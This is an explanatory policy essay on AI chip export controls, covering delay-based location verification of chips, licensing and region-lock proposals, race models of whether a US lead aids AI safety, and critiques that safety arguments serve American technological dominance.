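Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 12 milliseconds. The signal took 6 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a single landmark is enough to establish that the chip is not in China. The measurement does not reveal which building the chip is in, or even which country.

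IAPS tested the idea on real internet delays with an imagined landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which put the sender within 933 kilometres and made a location in China implausible. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which allowed any distance up to 4,848 kilometres. Shanghai is much closer to Osaka than that, but internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. An owner whose chip responds that slowly has failed to prove that it is outside China, but the chip may still be elsewhere, because an honest owner with a poor connection could get the same result.

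A cheat can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but never nearer, provided that the landmark uses the true speed limit. Radio and laser signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre. At that speed the Singapore chip could be up to 1,800 kilometres away, which still rules out Hainan. But IAPS found that applying the stricter limit everywhere might make it impossible to verify the location of more than half of honestly operated chips.

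An unsigned proposal with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would shrink the circles through calibration. Landmarks would regularly message each other to learn how far signals usually travel in a given time. They would message each chip about 20 times, keep the fastest reply, and flag a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days. Calibration makes the estimate more precise but weakens the physical guarantee. If landmarks assume ordinary internet speeds, a smuggler with a faster private fibre line could make a chip seem nearer than it is. IAPS estimated that a line covering the roughly 100 kilometres between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which the operator of a large cluster could easily afford.

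The basic method already works on H100 chips. A demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service, so a landmark network might not need new machines, according to Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is a tiny fraction of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

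Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own software for estimating a chip's location from delays in reaching the company's servers. Nvidia described the software as an optional service for customers who want to monitor their chips. It has since released a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which tracks power, temperature and faults, and checks daily that nobody has altered a chip's firmware. Nvidia did not mention delay-based location checks when it announced the release, and the firmware check works only on chips newer than the H100. Smugglers would not volunteer for the service, so supporters of the Chip Security Act want the law to require location checks.

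### From finding chips to disabling them

A location check can reveal that a chip may be in China, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. The RAND and CNAS papers of January 2024 proposed ways to make smuggled chips less useful. The RAND designs would exempt products from the two export categories named in the paper's title, 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

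In RAND's first design, offline licensing, each chip needs a renewable licence like Petrie's, and the owner can load the licence without an internet connection. If officials learned that a reseller had passed a chip to a banned buyer, they would stop renewing its licence, and the chip would soon become very slow.

The second design, fixed sets, allows fast connections only within a group of chips, as in the Bureau's example. A smuggler who gathered 40 sets of 256 chips would have more than 10,000 chips, but only slow connections between the sets. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, one set would need about three years to perform 10^25 operations. Fixed sets therefore reduce what a rival gains from smuggling, even if no one discovers it. A smuggled set would work as well in Shanghai as in Singapore, though, and could still train smaller models or run existing ones.

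CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip to enforce an operating licence. The module would stop the chip if its firmware or any required licence were out of date. An owner could lose the licence for obtaining the chip illegally or refusing a required check.

CNAS wanted to introduce the system in stages. Early licences could arrive as firmware updates for chips going to countries with a high risk of smuggling. Later chips would show if someone had tampered with them, which would be enough where inspectors could visit occasionally. Full tamper-proofing would come last, although a smuggler's customer in China would have physical access to the chips, which CNAS considered the hardest situation to defend against.

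Governments could also combine licences with location checks, so that a chip whose location could not be confirmed would slow down or stop. IAPS calls this region locking and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in one part of the world. It would make smuggling much less attractive, but it would also make errors more harmful. For example, a poor internet connection could shut down a hospital's computers instead of leading to a telephone call.

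### Why verification might permit more exports

Not all supporters of these features want to sell fewer chips. The CAIS Action Fund argues that the Bureau now has two bad options. It can restrict sales to any country where smugglers operate, which encourages honest buyers there to choose Chinese chips, or it can approve the sales and accept that smugglers will divert some of the chips. The Bureau could instead approve a sale to Malaysia on the condition that regular location checks show the chips have not gone to China. The seller would have less reason to fear that a customer was a shell company, and would learn sooner if it was.

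AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) applies this argument to "swing states", which have good relations with both Washington and Beijing. If the United States refuses to sell to them, Huawei may eventually supply them instead. The national-advantage case therefore also supports American companies selling as widely as possible outside China, because countries that build on American chips are less likely to depend on Chinese ones.

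CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise chip companies access to future export markets if they built specified security features. The department might agree not to extend controls to more countries, or to stop refusing licences by default for lower-risk customers in China. The companies would pay for the research because they expected to earn the money back in sales. CNAS was willing to let some Chinese customers have more chips if the government could control how those customers used them.

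All of this is an untested prediction about what officials would do. The Bureau could require location checks without approving more sales than before. Some foreign buyers might avoid chips that report to an American server. Washington may also relax its controls without waiting for verification. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and he doubted that this would last.

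### Whether the checks would stop smuggling

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* collects the main doubts, including that smugglers could fool the landmarks with proxy servers, virtual private networks or artificial delays. This objection is weak over long distances, because all these methods add time. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply through fibre would take at least 38 milliseconds, and no proxy could bring that down to 12. The objection is stronger over short distances. IAPS cites experiments in which attackers used delays to shift a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Seoul is only about 600 kilometres from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so South Korea would need many more landmarks than Malaysia.

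A better attack would be to steal the chip's key. A smuggler could put the key in a device in Singapore, which would answer the landmark while the real chip worked in China. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and very difficult to remove. In case somebody does remove it, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, explore identifying chips by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests, but it has not yet been tested against a determined attacker.

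CSIS also warns that a missing reply proves little, because some data centres have no internet connection and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. The CAIS Action Fund responds that owners of offline chips could accept periodic audits instead. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a simpler test that also works on chips in storage. The Bureau would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. If a tenth of a buyer's chips were missing, 30 such requests would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Staff would have to examine the chips properly, since a smuggler could send a replica.

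Location checks would have missed the shipments alleged in the Super Micro case while they were under way, but could have exposed them afterward. The servers allegedly went to China before anyone installed them, and a chip that isn't running can't reply to a landmark server. But if the buyer had been required to connect the chips by a certain date, thousands of them would have failed to reply, or replied too slowly from China. Officials could then have traced the missing chips to a particular buyer and stopped later shipments. Investigators would still have had to act on the alarm, and CSIS would rather spend the money on more investigators.

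IAPS, which supports location checks, expects them to deter large companies that fear exposure, and probably shell companies that would struggle to keep a false story consistent. A government that did not mind being caught could still use smuggled chips, though it would have to pay for the deception and might lose its suppliers. Supporters consider this enough because they want to make smuggling slower and more expensive, and partial success would still protect part of the lead.

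Chinese companies can also rent compute from data centres abroad, which American rules generally allow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents and attributes most of it to domestic chips and foreign cloud services. A location check would confirm that a rented chip was in Malaysia but would not detect that a Chinese company was training a model on it. CSIS wants cloud companies to verify their customers and monitor high-risk work, much as banks must watch for illicit payments. If Washington allowed more chip sales to third countries and left the rental rules alone, it could reduce smuggling and still increase the compute available to Chinese developers.

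## The claim that a national lead makes AI safer

Some supporters of chip controls think people don't have to choose between safety and national advantage. They expect powerful AI to be dangerous, and they want the United States, or a group of democracies, to be far enough ahead of China to deal with the danger carefully. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that with a two-year lead, "maybe we can spend six months" of it on safety. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them. He called his plan a guess that "may be futile".

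The full argument combines four claims:

1. Keeping advanced chips from China lengthens the American lead.
2. A long lead gives American developers time to make their models safe.
3. Countries can agree on limits more easily when fewer of them are at the frontier.
4. Countries that want American chips will accept safety rules to get them.

Few people put equal weight on all four. Amodei relies mostly on the lead and the time it provides, and more recently on the bargaining power. The blogger Scott Alexander defends the lead and thinks safety rules would use up very little of it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, but they think an American bid for dominance would be a disaster.

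### Whether denial lengthens the lead

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips. If China didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and they might use it to build still better AI and make a temporary lead last. He thought smuggling wouldn't change this, because traders can hide $1 billion worth of chips but not $100 billion. A year later, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted an essay in which he still put China "several years behind" in making frontier chips in quantity and expected the critical period to fall within those years.

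The United States clearly has more compute, though estimates of the gap differ. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap in processing power would be wider, because the American chips are faster. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander put the American advantage at about tenfold, which he thought gave the country a lead of one to two years. He also cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington also let Nvidia sell China advanced chips.

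The gap between the countries' models is smaller. Amodei judged in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones that were seven to ten months older. That was a competitor's opinion of a single model, but at the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest American ones on sale. American laboratories also have better models that they have not released, so their lead may be longer.

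One reason for the difference is that ideas spread, as in Gan's model, where most of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Another is that a country can concentrate its chips. CSIS argued that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. It thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep pace as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. CSIS expected concentrating chips to fail eventually, since a single model might need millions of them by 2030. But Amodei told ChinaTalk that the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or in 2030 at the latest. If both are right, denying China chips will work best just as the critical period is ending.

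None of this is a fair test of what strict controls could do, because many chips have been smuggled past the actual controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, far more than the few tens of thousands of chips that Amodei was prepared to ignore. Supporters of location verification can reasonably argue that the lead would be longer if the government knew where the chips were.

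### Whether anyone would spend the lead

Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. The Americans could stop for six months to make their models safe and still be six months ahead, whereas if they started only three months ahead, the same stop would leave them three months behind. A longer lead therefore gives developers more time to work on safety without falling behind, but it doesn't make anyone safer if they use all 12 months to train larger models.

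How much of its lead a government would give up depends on the margin it wants to keep. A government content to be six months ahead could give up half of a 12-month lead, whereas one that wanted a full year's margin could give up none. Amodei himself gives a reason to want a large margin. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. A president who believed this would work hard to get a lead and then be very reluctant to give any of it up.

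A country can stay ahead in AI by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei prefers to hold the rival back with export controls because he knows that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. In principle, a country can hold back its rival without hurrying its own developers.

Alexander thinks safety costs so little that the conflict hardly matters. He estimated that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, and that the next likely demands, independent audits and location verification for chips, might add another 1 per cent. A company able to train a model 10 times larger than China's best could then still train one about 9.8 times larger. The estimate is rough and covers testing and paperwork, not a six-month pause. The United States doesn't need a long lead to adopt rules this cheap, and if they aren't enough, the cost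 will be much more than 2 per cent.

American companies were ahead of Chinese ones throughout 2025 and 2026, and there is little sign that they used the lead to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, each time for about two weeks at most. *Racing to Ruin*, an economic model of two firms whose research could cause a disaster, quotes Amodei as preferring a slower pace but finding it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down. By September 2026 he had published an essay called *We must pace the frontier* (cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models that autumn. They may still have taken more care than they would have without a lead over China, but nobody can observe this directly.

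The companies' main difficulty is that they also compete with each other. If OpenAI is one month ahead of Anthropic, it can't pause for six months without falling behind, even if both are a year ahead of China. Amodei answers that a single law can bind all the American companies, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he called for compulsory outside testing of the largest models and for government power to block dangerous ones. His argument that a lead makes AI safer therefore depends on domestic regulation as well as export controls, and a government could easily adopt the controls without the regulation.

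### A model of the race

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study how a lead affects caution. In the best-known model, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021). If a disaster occurs, everyone's payoff is 0.

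Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader's is higher by 0.3. If each team thinks defeat is as bad as disaster, the follower will give up every precaution to win. To stay ahead, the leader must then cut its own safety level to 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Now suppose each team thinks a safe victory by its rival is worth half as much as its own. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 while the follower chooses 0.3. The follower could win by cutting its safety very slightly, but it would then have only a 0.3 chance of a safe victory, worth 1. If it loses, it has a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is equally good, so it has no reason to cut.

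The same calculation shows what could happen if export controls lengthened the lead by half.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Value of a rival's safe victory (own victory = 1) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 55% |

If the controls lengthened the lead and changed nothing else, the chance of disaster would fall from 40 to 10 per cent, as Amodei would hope. But if they also led both sides to believe that defeat would be as bad as disaster, the chance of disaster would rise to 55 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a supporter of denial has to consider how much hostility it creates as well as how much time it gains.

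Safety also depends on what the teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a strong reason to drop precautions. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result with a later model, in which rivals take fewer precautions if they learn that they are close but compete less if they learn that they are far apart. *Information in risky technology races* concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems helpful at least in the early, uncertain stages, and warns against relying too heavily on any single model.

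Chip registries and location checks would supply some of this information, because they would show how much compute each country has. American developers might relax if China had far less than Americans feared, but they might hurry if it had gathered enough for one leading laboratory. The risk that they would hurry is a weaker objection to verifying a treaty, because the teams in the racing model have no agreement to keep.

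### Control, diffusion and leverage

The claims about fewer competitors and bargaining power concern the rest of the world as well as China. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, distinguishes three strategies for exporting American AI. The United States can keep the most advanced technology within a small group of close allies (control), sell widely so that other countries come to depend on American products (diffusion), or sell to countries that make concessions in return (leverage).

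People who expect sudden and enormous advances in AI tend to favour control. Businesses tend to favour diffusion. So do analysts who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and who doubt that a few months' lead in inventing it will matter much. Supporters of leverage include people who want to spread safety standards, such as Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, and diplomats who want concessions on other issues.

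Winter-Levy named chip registries and monitoring as possible conditions of a sale under the leverage strategy. The other chip features in this table follow from each strategy's goal.

| Strategy | Who gets advanced chips | Suitable chip features |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The United States and close allies | Location verification; operating licences or region locks that disable smuggled chips; limits on connecting chips |
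| Diffusion | As many buyers as possible | Attestation that protects customers' data; optional location checks |
| Leverage | Countries that accept American conditions | Registries, attestation and compute metering to check the conditions; renewable licences to enforce them |

A safety advocate could want the features in the first or third row. Alexander notes that chip tags would help monitor an international pause and make smuggling much easier to stop.

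The safety argument for control is that two countries in a race are already tempted to cut corners, and a third or fourth competitor would make restraint harder. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger. But this is mainly a reason not to help new competitors, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, reach the frontier. China is already close to it, so any useful agreement would have to include China. Denying countries chips can even create competitors. Winter-Levy reported that Saudi Arabia, which had trouble buying American chips, was forming more joint ventures with Chinese companies and had invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

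Leverage has worked at least once. The Emirati company G42 reportedly sold its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment before the US government approved its partnership with Microsoft, which included security rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed something similar on a much larger scale, a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and he hopes every country eventually would.

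China is the hardest country to influence by promising chips. Such a promise is useful in bargaining only if the American government might keep it, and Amodei wants no advanced chips to go to China during the critical period. His coalition would also require its members to reject AI-powered repression, so the Chinese government would have to change how it rules before it could join. That is a much larger demand than a cap on training. For now, American leverage is therefore more likely to bring safety rules to the United Arab Emirates than to China.

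The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, tried to combine all three strategies. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy none. Most other countries could each import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if they signed an agreement with Washington. In May 2025, before the rule took effect, the Trump administration moved to repeal it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, warned against pushing any of the strategies too far. Selling freely would help smugglers, and separate bargains with dozens of governments would overwhelm the officials responsible. Extreme control might anger Japan and the Netherlands enough that they dropped their own limits on selling chip-making machines to China, which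 would shorten the American lead that the policy was meant to lengthen.

### How China might respond

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too, and that people overestimate what it would gain by winning. A country can deny chips to a rival without hurrying its own developers, but the rival may not see the difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which the winner gains a large advantage, and finds that fear of coming second removes the value of waiting, however terrible the shared catastrophe might be. If China behaved like the players in this model, it would use America's six months of safety work to catch up, and would take little care with its own AI.

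Alexander doubts that a smaller American lead would calm China, because he thinks China is determined to make its own chips whatever the United States sells it. He also points out that anyone who wants to keep the lead small should not object if safety rules shrink it. But he says Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, and are content to follow a year or two behind and win by using AI in factories, robots and drones. If he is right, China has not yet joined the race that he and Amodei fear most, and American talk of lasting dominance could persuade it to join.

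Some supporters of export controls dislike how Amodei defends them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with him on chips but thinks an "aggressively adversarial framing" makes good outcomes less likely. Amodei believes there is little cooperation to lose. He told ChinaTalk that American officials had found little interest in AI safety in Beijing, and that both countries would race by default unless somebody produced overwhelming evidence of danger. He still thought the countries should try to cooperate, and that treaties might make things "10% safer". If such evidence appeared, Chinese officials might suspect, after years of export controls, that a proposed cap was another way to keep them behind.

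China could also attack the lead directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and that a state that saw a rival approaching dominance would sabotage the rival's training runs, at first by hacking and perhaps eventually with missiles. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and predicts that it will restrain everyone. If that is right, a longer lead is less secure, and the leading country could not count on a quiet six months to work on safety.

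Hendrycks and his co-authors still want extensive chip controls, including firmware for location checks, operating licences and region locks. These are aimed mainly at terrorists and "small pariah states", because threats of sabotage deter only governments that behave rationally. Their plan is not neutral between the United States and China, since they want inspectors to catch smuggling to China and the West to keep its advantage in chips. But they compare AI chips to enriched uranium, which the United States wants Russia to guard carefully too. They argue that if the United States tracked its own chips this way, it might encourage China to do the same.

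Dependence on Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips, is a further danger. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a Chinese invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI and could give China the lead. They recommend building factories elsewhere. Critics of denying China chips can add that the fewer Taiwanese-made chips China is allowed to buy, the less it loses if the factories stop. This is plausible, but Beijing would consider many other things before starting a war, and there is no good evidence that export controls have made an invasion more likely. The risk would be greatest if Chinese leaders came to share Amodei's view that a few years' lead in AI could settle the balance of power permanently.

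## The charge that safety arguments justify technological dominance

If a few years' lead in AI could determine the balance of power, that lead would matter to every country, including the many with no prospect of building advanced AI themselves. Critics of the American chip controls think the controls serve technological hegemony, one state's power to set the terms on which others may use an essential technology. They regard safety as, at best, a respectable reason for a policy the US government wanted anyway.

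The charge can mean three things. One is that safety is a pretext, and the people who cite it really want dominance or profit. Another is that chip controls entrench American dominance whatever anybody intends. The third is that safety arguments legitimize dominance by giving scientists, allied governments and the public a reason to accept a policy they would otherwise resist. This last claim is the hardest to answer because it can be true even if every safety advocate is sincere.

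Senator Ted Cruz has come closest to alleging a pretext. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that large AI companies were influencing policy from inside the government to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, is more concerned with effects. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (mid-2025), he grants that the people who first wanted to govern AI through compute "may have been rightly concerned" about terrorists, but he objects to what their idea became. Vili Lehdonvirta and his colleagues at Oxford provide the best evidence of entrenchment, though they accuse nobody of bad faith. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay in political economy, comes closest to the charge of legitimation,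 but it is about the language of national security, and its argument would have to be extended to apply to safety advocates.

### Triolo's history of the controls

Triolo begins with researchers who worried about anyone misusing AI. A 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, drew attention to computing power. Jack Clark, who co-wrote it, later co-founded Anthropic. In 2021 and 2022, Triolo writes, the general concern "morphed into a focus on China in particular". The fear was now that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse AI or gain a lasting advantage by being first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Meanwhile, officials in Washington had become interested in choke points, technologies with so few suppliers that one government can cut others off. Triolo thinks these two ideas together produced the export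 controls of October 2022.

He also names the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as an indirect source of the idea that compute is a choke point. But in the quoted passage, Bostrom considers a small group more likely to pull far ahead through a breakthrough in algorithms than by controlling most of the world's computing power.

Triolo then looks at funding and personnel. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, was a major donor to CSET. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry that AI could cause human extinction. Former CSET staff went to work at the White House and the Commerce Department, where Triolo says they drove the export controls and heavily influenced Jake Sullivan. Two wealthy supporters of the movement, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were also early investors in Anthropic, which has urged the government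 to keep strict controls.

The blogger Jacob Davis makes a harsher version of this argument in *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (February 2025). He attributes the controls to a "clique" that CSET incubated. He complains that investors who bet too heavily on compute lost money when DeepSeek released its R1 model, while the policy advisers who made the same bet kept their jobs.

### What the records show

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a $55 million grant in January 2019 to launch CSET and lists two more in 2021, which bring the total to about $102 million. A CSET notice also puts its funding at over $100 million.

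CSET staff did also move into government. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, took three White House posts in technology and national security, as MeriTalk reported. Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, became the administration's senior director for technology and national security, according to CSET. Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny then recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET. The news site Semafor has called Buchanan one of the key architects of the chip controls. Georgetown University kept paying his salary while he worked at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed it every month.

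Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021. FinSMEs (2021) reported that Tallinn led the round and that Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Schmidt later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Moskovitz's stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

A donor who cared about AI safety, and who also owned part of Anthropic, paid for the research centre that several architects of the controls came from. This is a good reason to ask about motives, but it doesn't show that safety was a pretext. The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. When Open Philanthropy explained the first grant, it said that security officials were too focused on technological superiority, and that "the single-minded pursuit" of it could make accidents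 and arms races much more likely. This may have been public relations, but it would be a strange thing to publish for a donor who wanted to promote American superiority.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had spent his career working both to keep his country ahead of China in AI and to make AI safe. Someone using safety as a pretext would hide the other purpose, but Buchanan stated both in one sentence.

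Triolo's dates also conflict with Helen Toner's account. Toner helped to found CSET and was leading it in September 2025, when she gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. She said CSET had identified chip-making machines as a choke point in 2019, and her interviewer, Wiblin, describes CSET as influential in the analysis that led to controls. Toner's reasoning was that if China couldn't buy the machines, it would stay dependent on American chips, and she still considers this "strategically very solid". Her account fits Triolo's description of CSET as an early source of the focus on China, but not his account of a concern with misuse that narrowed in 2021 and 2022. It also gives critics stronger evidence than an inferred motive, because Toner says plainly that China's dependence is an advantage for the United States.

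Davis offers less evidence than Triolo. He lists the government jobs of people from CSET but doesn't report what they argued in those jobs, and he often says only that they "apparently" shaped the policy. He mentions a CSET analyst who warned against relying on compute alone, then dismisses the warning as CSET hedging its bets. If agreement and disagreement both count as signs of a clique, no evidence could show that CSET isn't one.

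Even a complete record of who paid whom would not refute the case for controls, because someone can profit from a sound argument. The same applies to Triolo, who advises technology and finance companies on political matters in China and elsewhere, according to Lawfare. Some companies of that kind lose sales because of export controls, but his argument may still be right. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim, such as when officials cite secret intelligence about a rival's progress.

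### Controls that needed no safety argument

Washington was restricting Chinese technology companies before safety advocates had much influence there. Phenomenal World recounts that the defence authorisation act for 2019 barred federal agencies from buying equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. The Federal Communications Commission later declared both companies threats to national security. Toner says the Chinese government had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would impose such restrictions.

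The Bureau of Industry and Security also based the October 2022 chip rule on military and human-rights concerns. ChinaTalk, which praised the rule, made the case for such controls without mentioning safety. It argued that hardware offers democracies their best chance of a long-term competitive advantage over China, and that only aggressive government intervention can preserve that advantage. American officials would have had enough reason to restrict the chips even if they had never heard of AI safety.

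However, the official reasons don't quite match the rule's design. Toner points out that drones carry small chips, and that the image and speech recognition used for surveillance doesn't require huge clusters. Controls on the most powerful data-centre chips make more sense as a way to stop China building very advanced AI. If officials already had that goal in 2022, any pretext was the reverse of the one critics allege, because officials would have been using the language of weapons and human rights to cover a concern about powerful AI. That concern could have been about safety, American advantage or both, and the text of the rule doesn't show which.

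### A census of computing power

Whether chip controls entrench dominance depends partly on where the chips are, not on what Buchanan or Moskovitz wanted. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), made the first attempt to map the chips that anyone can rent from large cloud companies.

The researchers covered Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Each company divides its service into regions, which are groups of connected data centres near a particular city, and customers have to choose one. The researchers listed every region as of October 2023 and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They looked for the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020, the H100 from 2023 and two versions made for China, but didn't find either of the China versions in any region. They also interviewed ten experts from cloud companies, research and government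 policy.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong and Taiwan separately. Only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips. China had 27 of these regions, the United States had 22, and the rest of the world had 52. The H100, the best chip at the time, was available in eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The researchers sorted countries by the best chip available in each, because they considered the V100 adequate for running models but probably too slow for training advanced ones.

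| Group | Number of countries | Best chip for rent | What a government could control through local data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 | H100 (United States), A100 (China) | Training and use |
| Compute North | 15 | A100 or H100 | Training and use |
| Compute South | 13 | V100 | Mainly use |
| Compute Desert | All others | None | Neither |

Of the countries that Lehdonvirta and colleagues place in the Compute North, only India is outside the rich global North. The Compute South includes Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Taiwan. Taiwanese factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, but Taiwan's single cloud region offered only the V100. Manufacturing chips evidently doesn't give a government much control over how people later use them.

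The census counts places where chips are available, so a region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with thousands. It leaves out Google's own AI chips, private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland therefore falls in the Compute Desert, even though its LUMI supercomputer has 11,912 processors made by AMD, an Nvidia competitor. The experts thought American regions probably had more chips of each type, so a full count would likely widen the gap.

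The same team has since repeated the exercise. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips, spread across 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries could support training, up from 17 in 2023, though part of the increase may come from counting nine cloud companies instead of six. More than 150 countries still had virtually no such compute, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

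Export controls explain China's lack of H100s but very little about where advanced chips are located elsewhere. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that cloud companies put their best chips near the first large group of customers, who were mostly American. Developers in other countries could send their training work to the United States without much loss of speed, so the companies had little reason to put those chips elsewhere. They spread older chips more widely because services such as voice assistants respond faster when the data centre is nearby. Commerce therefore created most of the inequality, and it would persist even if Washington ended every export control. The critics' better argument is that controls turn a commercial advantage into legal authority and make it harder for other countries to catch up.

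### Who decides when the rule is in the chip

Lehdonvirta told TIME that if AI runs or trains on infrastructure in a country, "you can enforce compliance". For example, a government in the Compute North could demand an audit before a cloud company trains a large model there. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also counts this power among the benefits of hosting data centres. A small state that can't regulate a company in California, and whose market is too small to influence one, may have no other way to affect how AI develops. Regulation through data centres could therefore spread some power beyond the United States and China.

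Regulation through chips could reduce a country's control over the data centres on its territory. Suppose a data centre in Chile uses chips that need a new licence every week from an office in Washington. The Chilean government could still forbid a training run that Washington had licensed, by ordering the data centre to stop, but it couldn't permit a run that Washington had refused, because the chips wouldn't work. Countries in the Compute Desert would have even less influence because they have no large data centres to regulate, though their citizens would use AI systems shaped by the rules and suffer if the rules failed.

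*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides a country's control over compute into three levels: how much compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. Ownership matters because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets law enforcement demand data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Operating licences would add a fourth level, the nationality of whoever signs them, which could override the other three.

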